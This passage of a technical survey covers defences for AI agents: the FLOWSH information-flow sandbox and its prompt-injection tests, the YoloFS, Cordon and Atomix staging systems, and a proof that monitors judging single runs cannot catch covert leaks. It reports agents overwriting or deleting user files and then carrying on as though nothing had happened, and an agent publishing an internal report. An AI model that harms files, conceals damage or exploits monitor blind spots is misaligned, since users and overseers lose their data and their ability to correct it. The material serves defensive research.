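| Starts | Puts the script in a new sandbox and gives it the label of the agent's conversation, which includes web pages | Untrusted, public |
| Opens the paper | Adds the paper's label | Untrusted, public |
| Opens the design document | Adds the document's label | Untrusted, for the user and the research team only |
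| Writes the comparison to a file | Keeps the file in a separate layer | Unchanged |
| Contacts the website | Blocks the request, because the website isn't a permitted reader | Unchanged |
| Ends | Checks the new file, moves it into the project and saves the label with it | Unchanged |

The sandbox lets the script exchange information with the outside world only through files and the network, and FLOWSH monitors both. A monitor in the operating system's kernel reports every file opened by the script or any program it starts. The monitor identifies the file itself rather than its path, so a misleading link can't hide which file was opened. Opening a file counts as reading all of it. If the monitor fails to record a file, FLOWSH gives the command the most restrictive label.

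FLOWSH can delay file changes because it writes them to a layer on top of the real files. The script reads its own changes, while every other program still reads the old files and can't act on the changes. When the script ends, FLOWSH checks each changed file against the command's final label. In the configuration that Kim and colleagues tested, a command with an untrusted label could change most files in the project folder, but not files such as Git hooks and editor tasks that other programs run later.

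If the rules block any file, FLOWSH asks the user to accept or reject all of the command's changes together. Applying only some could leave the project inconsistent, for instance if a command renames a file and then updates the name in a protected settings file. A user who wants only some of the changes has to reject them all and ask the agent for a narrower command.

Discarding a layer can't undo a network request, because the server can read the request as soon as it arrives. Holding every request until the script ends would also work poorly, since the script often needs the reply to continue. FLOWSH therefore sends all traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests, and checks each request against the command's label at that moment. If the script had contacted the website before opening the design document, the request would have gone through. The check also covers requests that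 only read a page.

When FLOWSH blocks a request, the script gets an error and keeps running. FLOWSH then reports the blocked destination to the agent, which can ask the user for approval to try again. If the user agrees, FLOWSH allows requests to that destination for one command.

The saved comparison keeps its label in the filesystem, so a command that opens it next week, in a new conversation or after a restart, inherits the restriction. Kim and colleagues point out that the papers on Tether and ActPlane, which also follow data through the operating system, don't describe how file labels survive a restart. The papers also don't describe how a user could approve an exception.

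### How many approval requests FLOWSH saves

Kim and colleagues wrote 17 knowledge tasks, such as scheduling a meeting from emails or sorting bug reports, and ran them with simulated services. They built 19 attack cases from the tasks that read untrusted data. They also used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of 89 shell tasks with no attacks. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol attempted every task three times with each defence.

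To compare the defences fairly, Kim and colleagues added an approval request wherever a defence could not guarantee that an action was safe. An ideal approver then refused every action that an attack had influenced and approved the rest.

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Requests per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Requests per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
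| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox, which blocks all file changes | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Data labels without monitoring inside the shell | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

FLOWSH needed far fewer permission requests than the lax sandbox but completed somewhat fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, only 29 of its 181 successful runs needed any requests. However, the test made the lax sandbox ask before every shell command, including those that only read. A developer who already uses allow rules or a permission checker sees fewer requests than that, so FLOWSH would reduce them by less.

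Monitoring inside the shell accounts for most of the gain on Terminal-Bench. The version with data labels alone had to treat the output of every shell command as untrusted and confidential, so it requested approval for every command. FLOWSH tracked which files and hosts each command used, and it completed the same number of tasks with about a twentieth as many requests.

### Running without an approver

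Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with nobody to approve anything, so each defence blocked whatever its rules did not allow. They assumed that once an attacker's text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything it wrote, so the results don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists prompt injection.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
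| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lax sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Data labels without monitoring inside the shell | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

All three failures of the standard sandbox came from the same attack, which changed an editor task file. FLOWSH blocked every attack and completed more tasks than the other two defences that blocked every attack.

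Without an approver, FLOWSH failed on the knowledge tasks only when they mixed untrusted and confidential data. It completed all 24 runs of tasks that used only trusted data, or untrusted data with nothing confidential, but only 6 of 27 runs of the mixed tasks. An approver raised that to 21 of 27, with about 2.5 requests per completed task.

Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Agents Rule of Two describe the danger of the same mixture. It is still unsafe to automate with FLOWSH, but FLOWSH requires supervision only when a command is about to send the mixture somewhere or change a protected file, whereas Meta's rule requires it for the whole session.

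The perfect score on trusted data also reflects a lenient rule. If nothing untrusted has influenced a command, FLOWSH lets it send confidential data anywhere, assuming the user wanted this. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site, which this rule would probably have allowed. Kim and colleagues say a team can remove the rule to catch such mistakes, though it may then face more requests and finish fewer tasks. Their tests covered only prompt injection.

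### What the ideal approver leaves untested

With the ideal approver, which always recognised an attack, no attack succeeded under any defence, including the lax sandbox. These results therefore measure how often a defence requests approval, not the quality of approvers' decisions.

Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed that real approvers are much worse. FLOWSH should reduce approval fatigue. In 39 of the 45 attack runs in which the malicious text reached the model, the first approval request concerned the attack, so no earlier harmless requests would have tired the user. But most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so many attacks would probably still get through.

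FLOWSH's requests can list the protected files a command changed, or the destination for confidential data, instead of only the command's text, so they might get better answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified this for either people or permission checkers.

### Time and unsupported programs

Shell commands took 412 to 982 milliseconds in FLOWSH and 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox. FLOWSH spent most of the extra time identifying the files a command had read and looking up their labels. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer overall and used 17% to 55% more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The extra time and tokens seem acceptable for an agent that works unattended, and Kim and colleagues suggest ways to prepare the sandbox in advance.

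The unsupported programs are a more serious limitation. When a command ends, FLOWSH ends every program the command started, because a program that kept running could pass on information outside the monitored routes. An agent therefore can't start a web server with one command and test it with the next. This restriction caused 21 of FLOWSH's 86 failures on Terminal-Bench, where it completed 26 fewer runs than the lax sandbox. FLOWSH also can't handle some kinds of network traffic, including the newest version of HTTP.

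### Reviewing a whole session in YoloFS

FLOWSH applies most file changes without showing them to anyone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the final decision on every change to the user. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for running an agent without approval requests.

The study began with 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the 207 reports that described real harm or a working attack, 44% involved overwriting data, 39% deleting it and 17% leaking secrets. Where the reports mentioned the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as though nothing had happened. Where they mentioned recovery, 40% of the cases ended in a permanent loss of some or all of the data. People are more likely to post about a disaster than a near miss, so these shares are a poor measure of how often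 agents cause harm. But the agents' reactions suggest that asking an agent is an unreliable way to find out whether something went wrong.

Zhong and colleagues presented YoloFS at SOSP, a conference on operating systems. YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's usual filesystem and stages every change until the user commits or aborts the session. The agent can't commit its own changes. After each command, it sees which files changed, and YoloFS saves a snapshot so the agent can return to an earlier state and try something else.

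Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS pauses a program when it opens a file that the user's rules don't yet cover, and asks the user about that path. The answer then applies to any command that uses the path.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In one of these, a program meant to check code for errors deleted two files, which Claude considered unusual. In the other 3 tasks, Claude took the damage for normal behaviour, as when a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original, but the changes were still waiting for the user's review. Each project had at most 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out more than it would in a large project.

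On 112 routine file operations, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task. Claude Code alone succeeded 98% of the time with 0.9 interruptions, and Codex succeeded 100% of the time with 0.4. The interruption count doesn't include the final review, which could be lengthy if the session ran hundreds of commands. An automated program played the user in these tests, so they don't show whether a person would spot a harmful change in a long list.

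YoloFS is much faster than FLOWSH. Reading and writing a large file took almost the same time as on the usual filesystem. In a test based on real work on Linux, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. But YoloFS doesn't track where data came from, so it can't tell whether a report contains a secret. It also leaves network requests to other tools.

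### Holding messages until the task is finished

Some outgoing actions can wait if the agent doesn't need a reply. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as a *transaction*, a group of changes that the software checks and commits as one unit. Local changes go into a separate copy of the files, and outgoing messages go into an outbox. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and drafts a message to the team. Cordon checks the message when the task is finished, and at that point its records link the message to the logs.

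Cordon's rule for committing a task *T* is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

The arrow means "only if". *C*ₜ stands for what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do, and the system's policy, all at the time of the commit. *E* is the set of outgoing effects, which must still be in the outbox. *W* and *D* are the files the agent has written and deleted, which Cordon must still be able to restore.

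Cordon stopped all 45 of the risky tasks that Chen and colleagues built, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. The tasks covered five types of multi-step risk that Cordon's rules are designed to detect, so they test whether the design works as intended, not how it handles unforeseen risks. Chen and colleagues say the guarantees don't extend to tools whose effects Cordon can't observe.

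Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, handle different effects in different ways. Their example is an agent that books a holiday:

| Type of effect | Example | When it happens | If the task fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | A hotel reservation | Immediately | Atomix cancels it, possibly for a fee |
| Bufferable | A change to a local file | When the task commits | Atomix discards it |
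| Irreversible | A confirmation email | When the task commits | Atomix never sends it |

The agent gets a real confirmation from the hotel, which it may need for the next step. For the email, it gets only a notice that the message is queued. Atomix sent none of the emails in 500 trials in which the task failed, and all 500 in trials in which the task succeeded. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email the wrong type, Atomix wrongly sent 300 of 500. The protection therefore depends on declaring correctly what each tool does, as it does with ToolFence's effect classes.

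Holding effects back also can't ensure that several irreversible effects either all happen or all don't. If Atomix releases two and the second fails, the first has already happened. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that no software above the services can fix this, and that the services themselves would have to support a joint commit.

### Undoing an effect after it has happened

Once an effect has left the staging area, the only remedy is to reverse it or make up for it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring things exactly:

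1. Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
2. The agent or user already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

A backup satisfies only the first condition. A leaked document fails the third however many backups exist.

Restoring a file can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it, and then restored the version the agent had started from. This returned the file exactly to its earlier state but erased the later edit. Merging the versions preserved the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph, but the merging program left overlapping edits unresolved. This is a reason to check changes before they take effect, when nobody else has built on them yet.

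Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 in the mildest of five classes, for tools that only read. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the least reversible class. They drafted these ratings with AI assistance, and the ratings are open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with an AI's suggestions, only 75 of 148 judgements matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter than the draft. Much of the disagreement was over whether to count the possibility that an outsider had noticed the change.

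### The price fix under staging

None of these projects tested the online shop whose pipeline deploys every push. What follows is an inference from their designs.

Suppose the agent corrects the price calculation and pushes the fix through FLOWSH. The team has marked its own code as trusted, and the agent has read nothing else. FLOWSH stages the local changes, finds nothing wrong and applies them. The proxy then receives a request to GitHub. In the tested configuration, it forwards any request from a command with a trusted label, so the push goes through without an approval request. GitHub then starts the pipeline, which changes the prices that customers see. FLOWSH's record ends with the permitted request to GitHub, so it doesn't include the pipeline run or the price change.

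The outcome might differ if the agent had first read a customer's bug report, which would make the label untrusted. FLOWSH would then ask the user before sending the shop's code to GitHub, because the code is private. But the user would see a warning about private code going to the service that already stores it. Most users would reasonably approve without learning anything about the deployment.

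YoloFS would do no better, because it doesn't control the network. If the user aborted the session afterwards, they could restore every local file, but the new prices would stay online. Cordon could hold the push in its outbox until the end of the task, which would give someone time to think, but the outbox entry would still describe it only as a push.

Kim and colleagues propose that FLOWSH could manage the agent's credentials and take into account what each one permits, which would narrow the gap. FLOWSH could then treat a push as a change to a repository, not merely as data sent to a host. It still wouldn't detect the deployment, which uses the pipeline's own credential on a machine that FLOWSH doesn't monitor.

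### What remote services would have to provide

A service could help agents stage their actions by offering a preview. Before accepting a push, GitHub could report which workflows the push would start and which deployment targets they would reach. GitHub already has to work out which workflows to run when a push arrives, so it could predict these effects much better than software on the developer's computer. The preview would cover only GitHub's own response, so any other company whose service watches the repository would have to provide its own preview.

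Services could also accept an action but delay its effects, as GitHub does for deployments. Besides requiring a reviewer, a team can set a timer that makes each deployment job wait, or connect an outside system that decides whether the job may proceed. The outside system could be a policy monitor like FORGE, which would examine the deployment itself instead of trying to infer it from a push. A timer alone protects the shop only if someone looks at the change before time runs out. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the limit on required reviewers for private repositories also applies to timers.

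For actions that involve several companies, a service could let an agent make a provisional request and then confirm or cancel it. A travel agent's software could hold a flight and a hotel, check both, and confirm them only when both are available. COMMITGATE's check on current approvals would fit at the point of confirmation. But every service involved has to support this, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that ordinary email servers and many web services don't.

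Reversal is the remaining option and the least developed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, describes rollback as the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and undoing external effects as rarer still. The shop could restore its old code within minutes, but some customers may have bought goods at the wrong price by then. Waghmare and Sufi's third condition would then fail, and the company would have to offer refunds or accept the loss.

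Easy reversal could also make people less careful. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that developers and users might supervise their agents less if someone else would undo the damage, which would shift the cost to whoever runs the reversal service. It suggests treating reversal like insurance, with users paying premiums and a share of each loss, and asks whether access should depend on how reliable the agent has been.

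## What cannot be detected by watching one run

FLOWSH checks a command's effects before releasing them, and FORGE checks a tool call against the events that led to it. Both examine a single run. Checks of this kind cannot detect some forbidden effects, because each run looks harmless by itself and the problem appears only when runs are compared.

Suppose an assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. It offers a colleague a meeting at eleven o'clock. If it would have offered ten o'clock had the calendar not contained a confidential interview, the offer reveals something about the interview. But the message looks the same whether or not the interview affected the choice of time. To find out, someone would have to give the assistant the same calendar without the interview and see which time it offers.

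The theory behind this problem predates AI agents by decades and starts from a definition of when a secret has no influence.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced *noninterference*. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can affect what is later visible to the second. The test is to repeat a run without any of the commands from users who are cleared for secrets. Everyone else should see exactly what they saw in the original run.

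Suppose a company's help desk numbers all its tickets in one sequence and hides confidential tickets from ordinary staff. An employee files a ticket and gets number 41. A manager files a confidential one, and the employee's next ticket gets number 43. Without the manager's ticket, the employee's second ticket would have been 42, so the system violates noninterference. The employee opened only their own tickets and broke no access rule, but now knows that a hidden ticket exists. Numbering confidential tickets separately would fix this.

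Strict noninterference is too strong for most useful software. The scheduling assistant has to reveal which times are free, and those depend on a private calendar. Practical policies therefore use declassification to specify which facts may influence the output, and forbid any other influence.

### Secure parts that form an insecure system

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting secure components can produce an insecure system. Anderson (2020), in *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, gives a small example. A device takes two secret input bits, *H*₁ and *H*₂, and encrypts them with a random bit *R* that it uses only once. It sends the result to a public output *L*:

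*L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *H*₂ ⊕ *R*

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Because *R* is random, *L* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret inputs are, so someone who reads it learns nothing about them. The device also sends a copy of *R* to a secret output, where a person with clearance could use it for decryption.

Now suppose an engineer connects that secret output to the second secret input, so that *H*₂ = *R*. Any bit combined with itself gives 0, and the encryption cancels out:

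*L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *R* ⊕ *R* = *H*₁

The public output is now the first secret input, unencrypted. The new wire only carries a secret output to a secret input, so checking the data labels at its two ends would find nothing wrong.

Anderson's other example comes from the rules that followed the Orange Book. These rules limited how many levels of secrecy one computer could handle. A computer with a certain rating could hold data from Unclassified up to Secret, or from Confidential up to Top Secret, but no computer could hold both Unclassified and Top Secret data. If someone connects one computer of each sort at the Secret level, the connected system holds data from Unclassified up to Top Secret, even though each computer stays within its limit.

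Much of the later research looked for conditions under which secure systems remain secure when connected. Most of the difficulty comes from feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when the connections contain no feedback, and they also gave a way to connect components with feedback that preserves it. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that a family of related properties is generally preserved when one system feeds the next, but generally not when the second also feeds the first.

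A designer can also require each component to meet a stronger security property. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes *restrictiveness*, which limits what users can infer about secrets. Connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. Weaker properties remain common because they are easier to satisfy. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld (2014), in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, examined the version of noninterference that several practical tools enforce. It allows a secret to affect whether a program's public work makes progress. Two programs that each satisfy it can leak when they run side by side. A stricter version, which also forbids leaks through progress, still holds when programs are combined.

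The agent loop is a form of feedback, so a team that has checked two tools separately still has to check what an agent can do with both.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a violation. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do next or what it would have done with other inputs. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way.

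A policy that such a monitor can enforce must consist of a test that applies to each run separately:

Policy(*S*) is true if and only if Test(*s*) is true for every *s* ∈ *S*

Here *S* is the set of all runs the program can produce. The monitor must also recognise a violation from only the steps taken so far. Schneider proved that only *safety properties* meet these requirements. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, where the event is recognisable after a finite number of steps and no later steps can remedy it.

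Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to track whether the program has read a file and, once it has, block any attempt to send. FORGE's rule lets a coding agent push only after security scans have covered every edit. This is also a safety property, although its monitor has to track more.

A promise that every request will eventually get an answer is not a safety property, because the answer could always come in the next step. Adding a deadline makes it one, because a monitor can then detect when an answer is late.

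No similar change lets a monitor detect violations of an information-flow rule from one run. Whether information passes from *x* to *y* depends on whether *y*'s value varies with *x* across possible runs. If a program prints 7 while a secret is also 7, the program may have copied the secret, or it may print 7 every time. The obstacle here is missing information about other runs, not undecidability.

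Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule. For example, the rule against sending after reading a file stops the leak, but it also stops every harmless message unrelated to the file. A stricter rule always exists, since a rule can forbid every run, so what matters in practice is how much harmless work the rule blocks.

Schneider's result concerns monitors that can only stop a program or replace a forbidden step. *More Enforceable Security Policies* shows that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce a larger class of policies, but they still work from the sequence of actions in one run.

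### Policies about sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general account of the policies that single-run tests can't express. They call the record of a run a *trace*. An ordinary property is a set *P* of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces belong to that set. A *hyperproperty* is a set **H** of acceptable systems, each represented by the complete set of traces it can produce. If *T* is the set of a system's traces, then

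*T* satisfies *P* if and only if *T* ⊆ *P*

*T* satisfies **H** if and only if *T* ∈ **H**

A limit on the mean response time over all runs is a simple hyperproperty. A run with a five-second delay is acceptable if enough other runs are fast, so nobody can judge it without knowing the other runs' response times.

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if *k* unfinished runs are always enough to prove a violation. Suppose a system splits a password into three shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and each run may print one share. A rule that the system must never reveal all three is 3-safety, because proving a violation may take three runs. Noninterference commonly takes a 2-safety form, in which two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs prove a violation. In the help-desk example, these are the run with the manager's ticket, where the employee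 gets number 43, and the run without it, where the employee gets 42.

These cases differ in how easily someone can collect the evidence. The three password shares come from runs that happened, so a monitor that keeps a record across runs could add them up. But someone has to create the second help-desk run by repeating the first with the secret changed.

Engineers who have the program can compare runs systematically. They run two copies side by side, treat the pair as one larger program, and check an ordinary safety property of the pair, such as that equal public inputs lead to equal public outputs. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the same method, with *k* copies, works for every *k*-safety hyperproperty.

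Taking away some of a program's permitted options can make it less secure when the policy is a hyperproperty, though not when it is a safety property. For example, a program might randomly print 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a developer removes the first two options, the program always prints the secret and violates the policy, even though every run of the new program was already possible in the old one.

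### A meeting time that depends on a secret

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to agents. It studies cases in which every action passes its own permission check but the actions together violate what the user authorised. In its main example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The assistant reads the calendar, works out the free slots and proposes one. Two runs might go as follows.

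| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Find a time for the team meeting | The same |
| Free and busy slots | Slots 10 and 11 are both free | The same |
| Reason that another slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Both offers are for free slots, and neither mentions the interview. But a colleague who knows how the assistant behaves could infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview.

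Pandey and colleagues state the rule that the assistant breaks as a condition on every pair of runs *t* and *t′*:

low(*t*) = low(*t′*) ∧ *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)) ⇒ α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*))

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| low(*t*) | The purpose and other inputs that are not sensitive | The request for a team meeting |
| hi(*t*) | Sensitive information the agent may read | The calendar, including the reasons |
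| *D* | The part of that information that may influence what the agent discloses | Whether each slot is free |
| obs(*t*) | What the agent discloses | The message with the offer |
| α | The part of the disclosure that matters to the policy | The slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient |

In words, if two runs have the same purpose and the same free and busy slots, the assistant must make the same offer in both. The two runs in the example meet these conditions, but the assistant offers different slots.

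A violation is possible only if the assistant has some freedom of choice. If it always offered the earliest free slot, the free and busy times would determine its answer, and the reasons for the busy times could not affect it. People use language models for such tasks partly because they want more judgement than that, and that judgement could let a secret influence the result.

### Why a monitor of single runs misses it

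Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor judges each run separately and never raises a false alarm, it detects no violation of this condition. The proof takes three steps:

1. Consider any run *t* by itself. The only comparison available is between *t* and *t*, and a run always discloses the same thing as itself. Every single run therefore satisfies the condition.
2. A false alarm is an alarm about a run that satisfies the condition. A monitor with no false alarms therefore never raises an alarm about any run.
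3. It follows that the monitor raises no alarm about either run in a pair that violates the condition.

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor decides or how much of the run it can observe, so it applies to a person answering approval requests, a permission checker with a better model, and a rule engine with perfect data labels.

This result depends on what counts as a false alarm. Suppose the assistant wrote in its reasoning that it had avoided slot 10 because of the interview. A reviewer who read this would have good grounds to object, but under the theorem the objection would be a false alarm, because the run taken alone still satisfies the condition. A monitor of single runs can therefore be more useful in practice than the word "none" suggests, but it would rely on the agent to write down the real reason for its choice.

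Without such a clue, the monitor may be unable to tell a leak from a harmless choice. An assistant that always prefers the later of two slots would also offer slot 11, and it would leak nothing. Pandey and colleagues use this idea to extend the result to agents that make random choices, as language models usually do. If a monitor sees the task, the free and busy slots and the offer, but not the hidden reason for the offer, then a harmless agent and a leaking one could both have produced what it sees, and any verdict it gives will be wrong for one of them.

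Random choice also makes it harder to compare two runs. An agent that picks a free slot at random will sometimes offer different slots on identical calendars, and this reveals nothing. Such an agent should instead be required to offer each slot with the same probability whatever the hidden reason is. To test this, an auditor has to repeat the task many times with each reason and compare how often each slot is offered. No finite number of repetitions can rule out a small enough difference in probability.

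### Nine models as judges

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge examples like this one. They wrote ten scenarios with different slots, hidden reasons and wording, and ran each three times. The models first judged every action separately. The models also did this for a harmless control, in which the assistant offered the same slot whatever the reason, and for an obvious attack, in which the agent received an injected instruction to forward data to an outsider. Each model then saw the two leaking runs together. The table shows how many trials out of 30 each model blocked or flagged.

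| Judge | Leaking runs, one action at a time | Harmless runs, one action at a time | Obvious attack | Both leaking runs together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |
| Six others, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 0 each | 0 each | 30 each | 30 each |

Kimi's three blocks probably reflect general caution, since it blocked a harmless trial too. All the judges stopped the obvious attack every time, so they were not approving everything.

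The zeros illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because a judge that saw one action at a time lacked the information it needed to block correctly, and a stronger model would lack it too. The comparisons are more informative because they show that access to the right evidence doesn't guarantee a correct judgement. Most of the models recognised the dependence once they had both runs, but Llama missed it in 13 of 30 trials. The published counts don't show how often the judges flagged a harmless pair when they saw both runs.

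The same leak appeared in a working program built with LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows. The program's guard checked tool permissions, purpose labels, the origin of data and the user's consent. It allowed all three actions in both runs, even though the assistant offered slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other. Pandey and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw in LangGraph, because any guard that examines one action at a time would have the same problem. The different offers could have come from a harmless way of breaking ties, a deliberate signal or a prompt injection.

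Pandey and colleagues also rated six kinds of guardrail against eight types of failure. Human approval of each tool call covered none, CaMeL covered five, and FIDES and a similar system, SAFEFLOW, each covered seven. All six missed the scheduling leak. The ratings are based on the published designs, and the systems were not run. Pandey and colleagues say they gave each design the benefit of the doubt, but a score of zero for human approval seems harsh, since an attentive person can at least notice an action unrelated to the task. The finding about the scheduling leak is better supported than the individual scores, because detecting that leak requires comparing runs, which none of the designs does.

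### Disclosures that add up within one run

Many failures of composition are easier to catch. Anderson mentions that a government might willingly release any single satellite photograph but not the whole collection, which would show what its satellites can do and what its intelligence agencies care about. A monitor that remembers what has already been released can enforce a limit on the total, so the limit is a safety property.

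Pandey and colleagues tested this with agents that answered questions about a calendar. The user's consent covered each disclosure on its own, but too many together exceeded it. They ran each agent 60 times without a guard, 60 times with a guard that checked whether each action fitted the user's purpose, and 60 times with a guard that kept a running total.

| Guard | Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit | Gemma-4 exceeded the limit |
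| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22 of 60 runs | 0 of 60 |
| Check of each action's purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Running total of disclosures | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 is well within chance. The purpose check caught little because each disclosure did serve the purpose. The running total stopped every excessive disclosure and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs used as controls. This is one synthetic task, and the guard enforced the same limit that defined a failure, so it was expected to stop them all. The result is still useful because it shows a simple count preventing excessive disclosures that a more careful check of individual actions mostly missed.

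Gemma never exceeded the limit, with or without a guard. Whether an agent exploits a gap in its permission system evidently depends on the model.

### A search for the leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6

The theorem covers what a monitor can detect, but not how often real agents leak in this way. To measure that for one model, Pandey and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 scheduling tasks in which the free and busy slots stayed the same and only the hidden reason changed. They found no leaks in 80 runs, so the leak rate on these tasks is at most 3.7% with 95% confidence. The model shared times in most runs, so refusals alone do not explain the result.

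Their first analysis had instead found a statistically significant link between the model's replies and the hidden reason. They then read the replies and saw that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions. The link came from software that counted a particular word, and the phrasing happened to differ between conditions. They discarded the result because the policy concerns the slots, not the wording.

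That decision depends on the choice of α, the part of the disclosure that matters. If an agent's wording varied reliably with a secret, an attentive colleague could in principle infer something about the secret from it, and a team worried about this would have to include wording in α. The comparison would then produce more alarms, because language models rarely phrase anything the same way twice. Choosing *D* and α takes human judgement for any realistic task, as Pandey and colleagues acknowledge, and an auditor who chooses badly will flag the wrong differences.

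The good result also comes from testing one model on a few artificial tasks. A newer model could behave differently, and a permission system that checks runs one at a time would not detect the change.

How much this matters depends on the secret. A choice between two slots carries at most one bit, which is usually less serious than emailing the whole calendar to an outsider, but one bit is enough to reveal whether an employee is interviewing for another job.

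### Comparing runs and withholding the data

The theorem shows that a monitor that judges each run on its own cannot catch the leak without sometimes raising false alarms. Teams still have several other options.

One option is to accept false alarms and hold every offer for approval once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar. Information-flow control does something similar when it treats everything a model writes after reading confidential data as confidential. Holding every offer stops the leak, but it also delays the harmless offers and adds to approval fatigue. Even a careful approver would have little to examine, since the request would show only a time.

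Testing the assistant in advance avoids these interruptions. An auditor can prepare pairs of calendars with the same free slots but different reasons for the busy times, as in the study of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and check whether the assistant's offers differ. The calendars can be invented, so the test doesn't put anyone's secrets at risk. The test covers only the situations the auditor thought of, and the team has to repeat it whenever the model or its instructions change.

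A team could also compare runs while the assistant is working. The software would start a second copy of the assistant with the reasons removed or altered, and release the offer only if both copies chose the same slot. This roughly doubles the computation, and the second copy must not send real messages or change real files. This method suits short tasks with a clear result better than long coding sessions, in which two runs of the same agent soon diverge for reasons unrelated to any secret.

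For scheduling, withholding the data is usually the best solution. If the assistant that writes the offer receives only a list of free slots, the reasons the user is busy at other times can't influence its choice, and the team needs no monitor for this leak. Pandey and colleagues compare this approach to an older method called *secure multi-execution*, which runs a program once for each level of secrecy and gives each copy only the data for its level. Withholding the data requires an extra run if another copy still needs the full calendar. It also makes the assistant less helpful, because the assistant can no longer leave the user an hour to recover after a difficult interview.

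Withholding the reasons works only if the assistant cannot learn them any other way. An assistant with long-term memory may already know about the interview from an email it read last week, and leaving the reasons off the calendar would not stop that knowledge from affecting its choice.
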